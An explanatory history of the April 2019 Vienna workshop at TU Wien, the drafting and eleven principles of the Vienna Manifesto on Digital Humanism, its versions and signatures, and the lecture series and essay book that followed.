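# How the 2019 Vienna workshop produced the Vienna Manifesto and the TU Wien Digital Humanism Initiative

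## Why the workshop was called and who took part

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism is a statement about technology and society that came out of a workshop at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology, on 4 and 5 April 2019. The university's Faculty of Informatics (computer science) organised the workshop under its dean, Hannes Werthner. Participants finished the text online in the following weeks. The manifesto is dated May 2019 and lists 32 authors. The workshop also led to the Digital Humanism Initiative, an international group based at TU Wien that now organises lectures, workshops and publications. Its members use "digital humanism" to mean the view that people should study and shape digital technology so that it serves human values, needs and rights.

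In the two years before the workshop, some of the harshest criticism of the internet came from people who had helped to build it. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, told The Guardian in November 2017 that "the system is failing". The fuller quotation in Digital Journal shows that he was talking about advertising. He said that income that depends on clickbait does not promote truth and democracy, and that users have grown so used to manipulation that they think this is how the internet works. He still called himself an optimist, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Tim Berners-Lee on the Future of the Web*, though one with a storm blowing in his face. In Vienna the remark was used more broadly. The manifesto begins with it, and WWTF's *Digital Humanism*, a web page of the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), a research funder that supported the workshop, uses it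 to introduce a list of problems that includes data monopolies, polarisation on social networks, government surveillance and letting algorithms make decisions.

In *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), Prem, who takes part in the initiative's discussions, dates a wave of such criticism to 2018, when Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* appeared and Wired ran a cover declaring the internet broken. Academic computer scientists joined in. *Akteure, Instrumente und Themen für eine Digital Humanism Initiative in Wien* (Strassnig, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), a study that WWTF wrote for the city, singles out Moshe Vardi of Rice University in Texas, who had asked in a January 2019 column whether computing was having an ethical crisis.

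Werthner had come to these questions through commerce. He researched e-commerce, decision support and recommender systems (software that suggests products or content to a user), according to his speaker biography in CAIML's *WebSci'24* (2024), an event page of TU Wien's centre for AI and machine learning. He had also co-founded Tiscover, an early online travel platform. In an interview with Reisinger (2024) in *Digital Humanism*, he recalled that the platform had changed hands and then disappeared, and described himself as an observer of missed opportunities in Austrian e-commerce. He also saw opportunities missed at the European level, where local, regional and national interests conflicted and projects lapsed.

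Werthner, Prem and colleagues (2022) also open their preface to *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* with a scene from the tourism trade. At a 1994 conference on IT and tourism in Innsbruck, the audience dismissed talks on electronic markets and digital agents as "absolute nonsense". They write that these technologies now run the world and have brought fake news, privacy problems and doubts about the sovereignty of states along with their benefits. So Werthner was motivated from the start by both regret about business that Europe had lost and worry about democracy.

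### The term before 2019

Others had used the phrase "digital humanism" before the Vienna group did, and they had meant different things by it. The earliest use Prem cites is from 2011, when the cultural historian Milad Doueihi wrote in French of *humanisme numérique*. Doueihi started from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's division of humanism into three ages: an aristocratic Renaissance humanism that recovered the texts of antiquity, a bourgeois humanism that turned to the cultures of the Middle and Far East, and a democratic humanism of the twentieth century, tied to anthropology, that took in all human cultures. Doueihi added a fourth, digital age. He argued that technology had merged with an inherited culture and produced a new kind of social sphere, so one should understand digital technology as a culture in its own right.

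In 2015, the consulting firm Gartner used "digital humanism" in a more practical sense. As Strassnig and colleagues recount, Gartner contrasted "digital machinists", who regard people mainly as sources of error in an automated process, with "digital humanists", who design around the user, manage privacy and let people use software in ways its makers did not plan, as a Twitter user did by introducing the hashtag. Few others adopted this usage. An exhibition at Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts, part of the 2017 Vienna Biennale, also used the phrase. Prem mentions the exhibition in a footnote but does not explain what its curators meant.

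Werthner and colleagues write that they chose a term that the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld had introduced to the German-speaking world in their 2018 book *Digitaler Humanismus*, an ethics for the age of artificial intelligence. When asked what had prompted the workshop, Werthner named the book first. He told Reisinger that it deals with the limits of human beings and of computer science, partly through films. These acknowledgements date from 2022 and 2024. In its 2019 announcement, the faculty linked the term to the Renaissance and did not mention the book. The book's influence on the name is still plausible, because Strassnig and colleagues were already citing it in July 2019. Prem states that the group coined the name for its movement in May 2019, but the workshop had already used it in April.

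The term's vagueness was part of its appeal. Strassnig and colleagues found two readings in use. One emphasises "digital" and shades into posthumanism, the hope of overcoming human limits by merging with technology. The other, more common in German, emphasises "humanism" and holds that people should fit technology to human culture. Since neither camp had fully claimed the phrase, they concluded that a Viennese initiative could still give it a meaning. They also saw a drawback, because thinkers such as Jacques Derrida, Luce Irigaray and Michel Foucault had long attacked humanism for treating one picture of the human being as universal, and nobody had yet worked through that criticism for digital humanism. In their 2022 preface, the organisers took up the related charge that humanist education had supported belief in European cultural supremacy, and answered that digital humanism opposes colonial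 tendencies in today's technology.

In digital humanism, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists apply their knowledge to how engineers design technology and how states govern it. It is easily confused with the digital humanities, which instead use computers to study texts, art and history. Werthner called digital humanism "reflective computer science", meaning that computer science, his own field, needs other disciplines to describe and influence what its products do to society.

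### The advisory board and the city's study

Werthner had set up an international advisory board, whose members included Vardi, to evaluate the faculty's work and suggest future directions. He told Reisinger that the members could see how much computing was changing and felt uneasy about it. They asked whether computer scientists bore some of the responsibility, and soon agreed that answering this would take more than one discipline.

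Meanwhile, the City of Vienna was looking for its own digital strategy. *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (Mayer and Strassnig, 2020) reports that in 2018 the city commissioned WWTF to map local activity and propose a programme guided by digital humanism, as an alternative to technocratic plans for digitalisation. This involved a good deal of civic marketing. Vienna wanted to become Europe's digital capital, but Strassnig and colleagues saw no demand for another peripheral Silicon Valley. The city could instead appeal to the Vienna Circle, the interwar group of philosophers and scientists, and to "Red Vienna", its tradition of bold social policy. Strassnig and colleagues thought digital humanism would set Vienna apart internationally, but not for much longer.

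The study combined desk research, a comparison with programmes abroad and more than 20 long interviews. The interviewees included the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, Thomas Lohninger of the digital rights group epicenter.works, a trade union official, a technology journalist and Werthner himself. According to the report, the interviews were meant both to collect expert knowledge and to win the interviewees over to the idea. This makes the study weak evidence of demand, though it is still useful as an overview.

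The map showed plenty of activity but little connection between the groups involved. Strassnig and colleagues sorted the activity into eight subjects, from the digital economy and education to eHealth and the media, and twelve groups of actors. Some groups were well established, while others consisted of a few people. Hardly any interviewee could describe a digital humanism scene in Vienna, because there was none yet. The map also showed gaps, such as in Austrian economics, where hardly any group was large enough to do serious research on platform companies.

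Their remedy had three parts:

- a research programme in which computer scientists would work with the humanities and social sciences;
- a curated programme of events and experiments, run by two or three curators, each with €500,000 a year from the city for three years and a duty to double it from other sources;
- a publicity campaign using the city's own media.

WWTF offered to draw up the rules for the research programme quickly if the city paid, and later funded research in this field.

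Accounts of how the board and the study came together differ in emphasis. Woltran, Werthner and Metakides (2025), in *Digital Humanism*, trace the workshop to the advisory board, as Werthner did in his interview. Strassnig and colleagues begin with WWTF, which they say discussed its idea of digital humanism with the board in autumn 2018. The board was enthusiastic, partly because members such as Vardi were already pursuing similar aims, and it then proposed a workshop for the following spring. These accounts are compatible. The board probably raised the concern and proposed the meeting, while WWTF provided the connection to a city programme. It is unclear who first suggested the name. The WWTF account dates from July 2019, much closer to the events, but its writers were making the case for a programme in which WWTF had a stake.

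### Two days in April

The faculty held the workshop in a ground-floor lecture hall on Favoritenstraße, according to TU Wien Informatics' 2019 announcement, *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. One archive page, TU Wien's *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (2019), labels it an "online-only event". That is surely a mistake, because the timetable includes lunches and a dinner, and TU Wien's news report has a photograph of discussions in the breaks. Werthner's fellow local organisers were Julia Neidhardt, Peter Knees, Mete Sertkan and Stephanie Wogowitsch, according to TU Wien's *Support the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism!*. Support came from WWTF and from the city's department for economic affairs, labour and statistics, which had commissioned the WWTF study.

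The workshop drew more than 100 attendees according to the organisers' count in TU Wien's *Summary*, and about 100 according to the WWTF study, which also reports very strong demand for places. Vardi wrote in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main international computing society, that the workshop was meant to raise questions rather than provide answers. Strassnig and colleagues described it more ambitiously as an attempt to show possible answers to pressing social questions.

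Three sessions held four talks each. The titles below come from TU Wien's *Program* (2019), some of them without their subtitles.

| Session | Speaker | Field | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and impact of information technology | William Aspray, Colorado | History of computing | The Importance of Scrutiny to Digital Humanism |
| | Marco Aiello, Stuttgart | Informatics | The Implications of a Web Done by Amateurs |
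| | Allison Stanger, Middlebury | Political science | Consumers vs. Citizens |
| | Hans Akkermans, Amsterdam | Business informatics | The Internet as a Global Commons and the Design of TechnoSociality |
| Humans and society, AI and ethics | Mirjam de Bruijn, Leiden | Anthropology | The Digital Empire and Ways of Mobile Telephony in Africa |
| | Moshe Vardi, Rice | Informatics | The Next Revolution of Work |
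| | Guglielmo Tamburrini, Naples | Philosophy | Increasing Machine Autonomy and the Protection of Human Autonomy |
| | James Larus, EPFL (Lausanne) | Informatics | Regulating Artificial Intelligence? |
| Dynamics of a new world | Helga Nowotny, former president of the European Research Council | Science and technology studies | Imagining Our Digital Future |
| | Nikolaus Forgó, Vienna | Law | Internet Law in a Global Context |
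| | Geoffrey Parker, Dartmouth | Platform economics | The Transformative Powers of Platform Economies |
| | Manfred Hauswirth, TU Berlin | Informatics | Fostering Local Excellence in a Global Context |

The programme lists titles but no abstracts, so the best source for what people said is the faculty's own news report, *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (Vitt, 2019). Nowotny spoke of a "co-evolution between humans and machines" and wanted people to prepare for growing complexity and learn to navigate it. The organisers adopted the term. Their summary of the workshop describes co-evolution as the centre of the discussion, and the term appears again in the manifesto. Vardi discussed automated work and asked whether enough new jobs would appear to replace the old ones. He answered that nobody knows, and so the question is how to deal with the change.

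Larus, then dean of computer science at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, was sceptical. "Pleas for restraint and ethics might have little weight in the commercial race," Vitt quotes him as thinking. This doubt applies to the whole undertaking, since professors can do little more than plead unless somebody with power takes up their demands. Werthner suggested that the disciplines first hold a critical dialogue and then translate the result into politics, which partly addressed this doubt. Despite his doubts, Larus co-wrote the manifesto.

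Related work gives some idea of a few other speakers' interests. Parker had co-written *Platform Revolution* (2016), about how networked markets transform the economy. Strassnig and colleagues cite it when describing how limited Austrian platform research is. Woltran and colleagues credit a 2020 work by Stanger with the idea that the web turns citizens into consumers. In *Decolonizing the Future* (2025), Akkermans argues that computer science has gone from a technical to a "technosocial" field while its self-image lags behind. The last two works postdate the workshop, so they do not show what Stanger and Akkermans said there. Strassnig and colleagues also mention a detailed presentation of the Weizenbaum Institute, a German centre for research on the digital society, but do not say who gave it.

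### Who spoke and who listened

The organisers' summary lists eight disciplines: political science, law, sociology, history, anthropology, philosophy, economics and informatics. Five of the twelve speakers came from informatics and one from each of the other disciplines. That was a broad mix for a meeting run by a computer science faculty, but the seven speakers from other fields had no one from their own discipline on the podium to contradict them. Computer scientists chaired all three sessions and the closing panel.

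Of the sixteen speakers, moderators and panellists listed in TU Wien's *Speakers*, five worked in the United States and eleven in Europe: four in Austria, two each in Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and one in Switzerland. None worked in Africa, Asia or Latin America, though de Bruijn's talk was about Africa. Woltran and colleagues describe the 100 participants as coming from all over the world. The list of speakers does not support that, but the audience may have been more varied.

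No full attendance list has surfaced, so the audience is hard to judge. The closest substitute is the list of the manifesto's authors, whom the organisers describe as workshop participants. It contains everyone on the programme and sixteen more people. Of those sixteen, ten worked in Vienna, including two at WWTF, and six worked elsewhere in Europe. People willing to help write a manifesto are hardly a fair sample of a hundred attendees, but the list suggests that a large part of the audience was local and academic.

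The imbalance is plainer by sector. The organisers report attendees from government, industry and civil society, yet every speaker came from a university or, in Nowotny's case, from the governance of research. No technology company, regulator, trade union or campaign group had a place on the programme. WWTF had contacts outside academia, having interviewed Schrems, Lohninger and the union official, but of all its interviewees only Forgó and Werthner appear among the workshop's speakers and moderators. The organisers do not explain how they chose the speakers in either the announcement or the summary. An academic line-up suited a meeting intended to raise questions, and the idea had started with a faculty's advisory board. It suited Larus's problem less well, because nobody from the firms in the commercial race was on stage to say what would make them slow down.

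On the second afternoon, Nowotny and three computer scientists (Carlo Ghezzi of the Politecnico di Milano, Edward A. Lee of Berkeley and Hilda Tellioğlu of TU Wien) held a two-hour panel on lessons and next steps. Vardi and Werthner then led the last hour, scheduled for discussion of a "Vienna Declaration on Digital Humanism".

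## How the manifesto was drafted and what it says

Almost five years after the workshop, Werthner told Reisinger that the idea of a manifesto came from Hans Akkermans, one of the speakers, who wanted an outcry to colleagues in computing and other disciplines and to civil society. Neither the organisers' summary nor Vardi's column on the workshop names Akkermans, so this account rests on Werthner's memory. It fits the author list, which is not alphabetical and has Akkermans third, after Werthner and Edward Lee.

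It is unclear who turned the "Vienna Declaration" listed on the workshop programme into a manifesto. When Reisinger remarked that manifestos had always been political weapons, Werthner agreed that this one was a protest, aimed at people in power and at its own authors.

### When the text was finished

Accounts conflict on when the manifesto was finished. In the faculty's news report of 8 April, three days after the workshop, Vitt wrote that the participants had already published it. Werthner told Reisinger that they had proposed, discussed and adopted it at the workshop, and the publisher's note on Werthner's English-language book also uses the word "adopted". According to TU Wien's summary, however, the participants proposed and discussed the manifesto in the closing session, then finished it together online over the following weeks. Vardi gave the same sequence in his July 2019 column in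 Communications of the ACM.

The slower version is the best supported. Vardi led the closing session with Werthner and wrote his column within about three months of it. The column and the summary share whole phrases, so one probably drew on the other, and they are hardly independent sources. But the manifesto's May date also supports the slower version, since a text adopted on 5 April would more naturally be dated April. The Vienna Business Agency's brochure *Digitaler Humanismus* also puts publication in May. In July, Strassnig and colleagues wrote that worldwide distribution was still to come.

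Vitt's report still gives some idea of what existed in early April. It quotes a motto, "Put humankind at the centre of our work!", that does not appear in the finished manifesto. Other language in the report does appear there, including the flood of data that is "disrupting the very fabric of society" and the image of a crossroads. So the participants probably had a draft, or at least notes for one, and Vitt took it for the final text. Werthner's "adopted" may mean that the participants approved the idea and left the wording for later.

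The German translation that Strassnig and colleagues printed in July 2019 has a sentence about the stand-alone computer turning into a worldwide network. The English manifesto lacks this sentence, but Vitt's report has a very similar one. The German also clarifies an odd English line in which shifting power structures end up "blurring the human and the machine". In the German, the boundaries between personal and professional, private and public, and human and machine blur. The translators may have worked from a longer draft, or they may have put workshop material back in. No draft from those weeks has come to light, so nobody outside the group can tell who argued for which passage.

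### The authors

The PDF edition, TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), lists everyone on the workshop programme among its 32 authors. Fourteen worked in Austria, eight of them at TU Wien. Six worked in Italy, five in the United States, three in the Netherlands, and two each in Germany and Switzerland. Of the five local organisers named by TU Wien, only Stephanie Wogowitsch is not on the list.

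Two of the manifesto's authors, Michael Stampfer and Michael Strassnig, worked for WWTF and were also co-writing its study for the city. The study is therefore not an independent opinion on the manifesto, which it praises as the work of international star academics.

The Vienna Manifesto describes its demands as the result of a process that unites "scientists and practitioners", but the authors' affiliations show only the scientists. Apart from the two at WWTF and Nowotny, who chaired a research policy forum, all listed a university or research institute. None of the authors listed a company, ministry or campaign group.

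Prem counts 31 authors, probably because of a formatting error on the web page where TU Wien now publishes the manifesto. The page lists 32 people in 31 bullet points because James Larus and Marco Aiello share one.

### The diagnosis and its ancestors

The manifesto is two pages long. After Berners-Lee's remark, it lists several concerns: monopolies on the web, extremism that social media "orchestrate", the loss of privacy, the spread of surveillance, and filter bubbles and echo chambers, in which people meet only views they already share. It presents all of these as established. Researchers disagreed about echo chambers, at least, and the reference list in the WWTF study includes a 2017 article by Dubois and Blank, "The echo chamber is overstated".

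The Vienna Manifesto then describes a "co-evolution" of technology and humankind, in which digital technology both creates and threatens jobs, produces and destroys wealth, and helps and damages the environment. It adds that people make choices when they build technology, that these choices carry values and economic interests, and that many of them stay hidden in software. From this it concludes that people must shape technology according to human values and needs instead of letting technology shape people.

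This conclusion is slightly at odds with the idea of co-evolution, because if technology and humankind shape each other, nobody directs the process from outside. Lee, the second author on the list, argued in 2020 that neither engineers, nor organisations, nor society fully control how technology develops. Prem replies that partial control is still control, since farmers do not govern nature but still breed animals and cultivate land. That is a fair reply, though it supports a more modest claim than the manifesto's "must".

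The Vienna Manifesto appeals to humanism, the Enlightenment and the Vienna Circle for intellectual support. The Circle was an interwar group that developed logical empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from logic and from claims that experience can test. The manifesto borrows the Circle's critical rational reasoning and its work across disciplines. It does not mention that leading members, such as Rudolf Carnap, held that value judgements make no testable claims. This makes the Circle an odd source of support for a document made up largely of value judgements, although several members were politically active and might have liked it anyway.

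### The eleven principles

The manifesto presents its principles as an unnumbered list. The table numbers them in their original order and groups them by the people they address.

| Addressed to | No. | What the authors ask for |
|---|---|---|
| People who design and run technology | 1 | Design digital technology to promote democracy and inclusion |
| | 2 | Put privacy and free speech at the centre, and alter social media and platforms to protect them |
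| | 9 | Accept shared responsibility for the effects of technology, and understand that none of it is neutral |
| Lawmakers, regulators and decision makers | 3 | After broad public debate, set rules that ensure accurate predictions, fairness, equality, accountability and transparency in software |
| | 4 | Intervene against tech monopolies and restore competition |
| | 5 | Leave decisions that may affect human rights to accountable humans |
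| Universities and researchers | 6 | Work across disciplines |
| | 7 | Be aware of the special responsibility of universities |
| | 8 | Engage openly with society, reflect on research methods and defend the freedom of science |
| Educators | 10 | Combine the humanities, social sciences and engineering in new curricula |
| | 11 | Teach informatics and its effects on society as early as possible |

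Five of the eleven principles concern research and teaching, the authors' own work. These are the ones the authors could carry out themselves, but they are also the mildest. Under principle 7, for example, universities need only be aware of a responsibility. Principles 1 and 2 are far more demanding, but they don't specify who should carry them out. No principle deals with jobs or the environment, although the diagnosis mentions both and Vardi had devoted a talk to automated work.

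Later discussion has complicated the manifesto's blunt demand on monopolies. Prem reports a dispute over whether "monopoly" is the right word for the large internet companies. The sociologist Philipp Staab proposed in 2019 that they are better understood as owners of markets. For example, a company that runs an app store decides who may sell there, on what terms and for what commission, and it sees everyone's data. If Staab is right, adding competitors may not be enough, and regulators would also need rules for how an owner runs its market.

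### Human decisions in a job centre

Principle 5 is the most demanding. It requires that humans continue to make, and answer for, any decision that could affect individual or collective human rights. Automated systems may support them but not replace them. Prem summarizes the principle as covering all decisions that affect people, which is much broader.

The AMS, Austria's public employment service, provides an example from the time. Strassnig and colleagues refer to a model of job seekers' chances on the labour market there, and cite a news report that the disputed algorithm was sorting unemployed people into categories. If a person's category influenced whether they got a place on a training course, principle 5 would probably apply, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to work and to protection against unemployment. However, the manifesto names no specific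 rights and does not specify how direct the effect must be. Under the principle, a counsellor would have to decide who gets a place, using the category only as advice.

The Vienna Manifesto sets no conditions about time, information or the power to overrule the software. A counsellor with a few minutes for each client may follow the software's category almost every time, which would make the decision human only in form. The manifesto also leaves unclear which human's decision counts, since whoever drew the line between two categories settled many cases in advance.

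Principle 5 can also conflict with principle 3. If the model is more accurate and less biased than the counsellors, the demand for accuracy and fairness favours relying on it, but principle 5 still forbids letting it decide. The Vienna Manifesto does not rank the two principles. The best argument for principle 5 is probably accountability, because a rejected applicant can ask a counsellor for reasons and complain about the answer, even if the counsellor predicts no better than the model.

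The principle is harder to apply to social media. Deleting a post may affect someone's freedom of expression, so on a literal reading a person would have to approve every deletion, which is hardly practical on a large platform. The principle suits job centres and courts better than the platforms that dominate the manifesto's diagnosis.

Prem mentions later proposals for a human right to human decision-making. Unlike the manifesto, such a right could give the job seeker something to enforce if it were written into law.

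### Different versions

The manifesto's wording varies slightly between versions. In the 2019 PDF, principle 2 states that social media and online platforms "need to be altered" to better protect free expression, the spread of information and privacy. The sentence also appears in the English text that Strassnig and colleagues printed in July 2019, in the version TU Wien put online with its 2022 book, and in the French translation, TU Wien's *Manifeste de Vienne pour un humanisme numérique* (2019). The initiative's current web page omits it, leaving a statement that almost any platform could agree with, that privacy and free speech are essential values.

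The page doesn't explain why the sentence is missing. The omission was probably accidental rather than deliberate, because the same page lists two authors in one bullet and offers a French download that still contains the sentence. The page invites visitors to sign the manifesto, so anyone who relies on it endorses a weaker text than the authors wrote.

The German version is stronger than the English in several places:

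- It calls the eleven points *Kernforderungen*, core demands, rather than core principles.
- Decision makers must be *haftbar*, legally liable, where the English has "accountable". In the AMS example, that suggests a claim for damages as well as an explanation.
- Practitioners must take the benefits and harms of technology into account in their work, whereas in English they need only understand them and be sensitive to them.
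- Educators join the list of people addressed, and the authors tell everyone to get involved.

It is weaker, or perhaps just more careful, in one respect: principle 3 no longer mentions accurate predictions.

All of these differences were already in the German text of July 2019. *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* (Werthner, 2026), a reprint in an Austrian media education journal, is marked as slightly edited, but its substance matches the 2019 text. The most visible change is the loss of most of the asterisks that German writers often put inside nouns to include all genders, as in *Politiker\*innen*. Without them, the nouns refer only to female politicians, scientists and practitioners. The change looks accidental, because the asterisks seem to have disappeared in pairs, as happens when software mistakes them for italics markers.

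An EU project called EUDHIT has also written a plain-language version, which TU Wien offers for download. This version states that technology must serve people, "not the other way around". The workshop summary and Vardi's column both contain that slogan, but the 2019 manifesto does not.

### Objections and replies

Humanism has long been criticized as Eurocentric and colonial, and this criticism extends to digital humanism. Prem accepts the history but replies that digital humanism aims at technology that respects people in their differences. He writes that this requires giving other cultures a part in setting design goals, and that engineers may sometimes have to limit a technology for cultural reasons. The 2022 book's introduction, which TU Wien hosts, also addresses the criticism, citing the group's work on digital sovereignty and geopolitics in support of its reply.

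These replies describe the movement as it later developed, so they are a weaker defence of the manifesto itself. Its authors all worked in Europe or the United States, and it mentions inequality and inclusion but not colonialism. The German version is even more open to criticism because it places humanism alone at the centre of the path to an enlightened modernity, while the English version links the manifesto to humanism "and similar movements".

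A related complaint is that humanism gives too little weight to animals and the environment. Prem answers that digital humanists now discuss the energy use and climate effects of computing. This is true of the later debate, but it adds nothing to the eleven principles. More interestingly, he suggests taking "humanism" in the sense of the Latin *humanitas*, or kindness. Digital humanists would then ask how people should care for those whom technology affects, without first having to settle what makes humans special.

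The appeal to the Enlightenment has critics. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, of the Frankfurt School of social theory, argued that reason, which frees people from myth, can also become a means of dominating them. The editors of the 2022 book respond by citing Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the school, who warned that abandoning reason would also mean abandoning much of what it has contributed to law, democracy and science. But they concede part of the criticism and compare the knowing elite that worried Adorno and Horkheimer with today's platforms.

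In *Are we done with (Wordy) manifestos?*, Pezzano (2024) questions the whole approach, calling a digital humanism that mainly tries to make technology more humane "extroverted" and arguing for a move towards an "introverted" one.

The most practical objection to the manifesto is that it isn't binding and contains no deadlines, measures or penalties. Vardi's column offers a hopeful precedent for scientists who act on their own. In 1975, about 140 biologists, lawyers and physicians met at Asilomar in California and drew up voluntary safety guidelines for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Vardi credits the biologists with foresight. He contrasts them with Otto Hahn, who felt ashamed after seeing German chemical weapons used in the First World War, and Robert Oppenheimer, who helped build the atomic bomb and later opposed the fusion bomb.

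The Vienna group had less power to put its principles into practice than the biologists who met at Asilomar. The biologists met while their technique was new and largely confined to laboratories, and many of them ran such laboratories and could apply the rules themselves. The main American funder of medical research then made similar rules a condition of its grants. The Vienna group met when billions of people were already using the technology, and the group did not control the companies that ran it. The manifesto, which begins by declaring that the system is failing, has more in common with Oppenheimer's second thoughts. Asilomar is a better model for the principles on research and teaching, because professors decide much of what students learn and how departments work together.

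Werthner admitted to Reisinger that the authors were "mostly preaching to the choir". He defended the manifesto as a rather critical piece of self-knowledge for computer scientists. He also said that the authors had deliberately addressed practitioners of every kind, including the IT staff of public institutions, to reach beyond universities. His defence works for the curriculum, which people who already agree with the manifesto can change, but breaking up a monopoly or redesigning a social network depends on people who were mostly not at the workshop.

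## How signatures were gathered and a standing initiative was built

After finishing the manifesto, its authors asked the public to share and sign it. The English PDF from TU Wien ends with a QR code and a request to share it widely, and Werthner's German reprint repeats the request. A TU Wien notice shows that Werthner's research group also asked visitors to its website to sign. Individuals can sign through TU Wien's online form *Sign the Manifesto as Individual*, and organisations through *Sign the Manifesto as Institution*. Both forms send the data to Mailjet, a commercial mailing service, and neither mentions any check on who is signing.

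### Who signed

No known source gives a signature count from 2019 or 2020. Outsiders cannot identify the first signatories either, because TU Wien's public list, *Supporters*, shows only the ten most recent names.

BCSSS, a Viennese centre for systems science, became an early institutional supporter of the manifesto around the end of 2019, after a year of workshops on big data and digital health. It announced the decision itself and wrote that both technical universities and humanities departments supported the manifesto. Today's list of supporting institutions includes neither BCSSS nor any humanities department, so it is probably an incomplete record of who has supported the text.

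By January 2024, more than a thousand experts and organisations had signed the manifesto, according to Prem. TU Wien put the count at 1,269 people in May 2026, and it was still 1,269 in September. Signing has slowed from at least about 18 signatures a month in roughly the first four and a half years to fewer than 10 a month between January 2024 and May 2026.

TU Wien's website describes the signatories as "over 1000 leaders worldwide", but anyone can sign the form, so a signature doesn't show that someone is a leader. Of the ten most recent signatories, four gave a university or research centre and five gave no affiliation. The tenth wrote "Co-Autor", though the name is not among the manifesto's 32 authors. Three of the ten were from Austria, two from Italy, and one each from Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

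The count shows how many people cared enough to fill in a form, but not which of the eleven principles they had in mind or whether they changed anything in their own work. With only ten names visible, outsiders also cannot tell how many signatories are computer scientists, or how many the authors already knew. The signatories' backgrounds matter because signatures from people who design software would mean something quite different from the same number from people who attend lectures about it.

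The list of institutions is complete enough to examine. It has 15 entries:

| Type | Institutions |
|---|---|
| Parts of TU Wien | The university, its Faculty of Informatics, its library |
| Associations in computing | Informatics Europe, Austrian Computer Society, Informatik Austria, International Federation for IT and Travel & Tourism |
| Businesses | ProSelf International, Aschauer IT & Business, HSM Educação Executiva (Brazil) |
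| Campaign groups and other non-profits | epicenter.works, Anoxinon (Germany), Web Alliance for Regreening in Africa (Netherlands) |
| Other or unclear | eLibrary Austria Project, IUIC |

The list of 15 organisations that signed the manifesto is a poor guide to who helped, because it omits the City of Vienna and WWTF, which have both spent money on digital humanism. Three of the 15 are really one institution, which wrote the invitation, and ten are Austrian. Another signatory is Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments whose president in 2020, Enrico Nardelli, was one of the manifesto's authors. TU Wien is the only university listed, although the authors worked at many others, and no large technology company appears.

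### Translations

The earliest recorded translation is the German one, which Strassnig and colleagues printed in July 2019. Around the end of that year, BCSSS wrote that the manifesto was available in several languages. Later sources list seven, eight or nine languages, and these counts are consistent if they all include English.

TU Wien's *Introduction*, the introduction to the initiative's 2022 essay book, lists the manifesto as available in seven languages. Prem gives eight by the end of 2023, and in April 2024 TU Wien's website had eight versions: English, German, Italian, Spanish, Greek, Persian, Hungarian and Catalan. That September, TU Wien's *Public Event* (2024), a report on the manifesto's fifth anniversary, gave nine. The ninth language now on the website is French, so TU Wien probably added it between April and September 2024. "Translated into nine languages" is a slight exaggeration,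 since the nine versions are an original and eight translations.

French is last on the list. If TU Wien always adds new languages at the end, Catalan was the previous addition, some time between the essay book and the end of 2023, and the other six came earlier. The selection seems to reflect volunteers' offers more than a plan to reach the most readers, since there is a Catalan version but no Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese one.

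The plain-language version from EUDHIT, an EU project on digital humanism, is more recent. It was absent in April 2024, and TU Wien was advertising it as new in July 2026, in English and German. The text published by TU Wien requires humans to stay in charge of decisions that can "seriously affect" human rights, such as those in policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare. The original covers any decision that might affect such rights. The plain version is less strict but easier to apply, because a job centre clearly falls under it and deleting an ordinary social media post probably does not. It also requires platforms to protect privacy and free expression, which the principles on TU Wien's main manifesto page do not.

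### From a workshop to a lecture series

Werthner had a plan and some money for regular events before the pandemic. Vitt's *Vienna Positions Itself as Centre for Digital Humanism* (2019) reported that in November 2019 the city gave him a grant for "DigHumHub", a project to establish a hub in Vienna through international talks and interactive workshops. The grant was small, as the city paid at most €40,000 per project, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Project Call* (2019).

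The pandemic then moved the events online. The second workshop, on computing during COVID-19, took place on 14 May 2020. It lasted four hours instead of two days, and the organisers streamed the video conference on YouTube. In its announcement, TU Wien described the sudden switch to working from home and distance learning as a real-life experiment in digital transformation, and promised discussion of privacy and of how computing had helped to manage the crisis. The co-organisers included WWTF, Informatics Europe, the engineering association IEEE and the Digital Enlightenment Forum in Brussels.

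Less than four weeks later, on 9 June, Moshe Vardi gave TU Wien's one-hour online lecture *Lessons for Digital Humanism from Covid-19* (2020). The lecture series has continued since. TU Wien's published programme lists fifteen sessions between September 2025 and early October 2026, with speakers such as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt.

Going online made the initiative cheaper to run and easier to join. A speaker in Texas could give an hour of his time without flying to Vienna, and people who missed the lecture could watch the recording. According to the essay book's introduction, these events, "forced by the pandemic to be online", attracted a growing worldwide community. It includes no attendance figures, so the growth is the organisers' impression, though a plausible one.

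However, a four-hour stream leaves much less room for arguing with people from other disciplines than the two days of 2019 did. The organisers seem to have missed those arguments. When Austria went into lockdown in November 2021, they postponed their next workshop to the following spring, according to the TU Wien Informatics news list, even though they had plenty of practice holding workshops online.

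### The committee and the essay book

For the third workshop, in November 2020, Werthner chaired a programme committee of 26 people. TU Wien's *Committee* lists 14 of the manifesto's authors and 12 others. The 12 included Julian Nida-Rümelin, whose book had supplied the name, and Clara Neppel of IEEE. Marlien Herselman of the CSIR, a South African research organisation, was the only committee member working solely outside Europe and the United States. Four TU Wien researchers and staff who had helped run the 2019 workshop organised this one.

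In the essay book's introduction, the editors write that a programme committee jointly "governs" and directs the initiative. They put "governs" in quotation marks, which is sensible because a programme committee normally chooses speakers. They do not explain who appoints the members or what the committee can decide. At this stage the initiative was a group of colleagues around Werthner, with a university to host its website and prominent names to attract more speakers.

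These contacts also led to the book *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*, which TU Wien Informatics announced in September 2021 and Springer published in 2022. The editors invited colleagues to write short pieces in any form, then put the pieces through peer review. They received 46 contributions from 60 people and sorted the contributions into eleven parts, on subjects including AI and human control, platform power and the lessons of the pandemic. Several essays deal with the future of work, which the manifesto's principles leave out.

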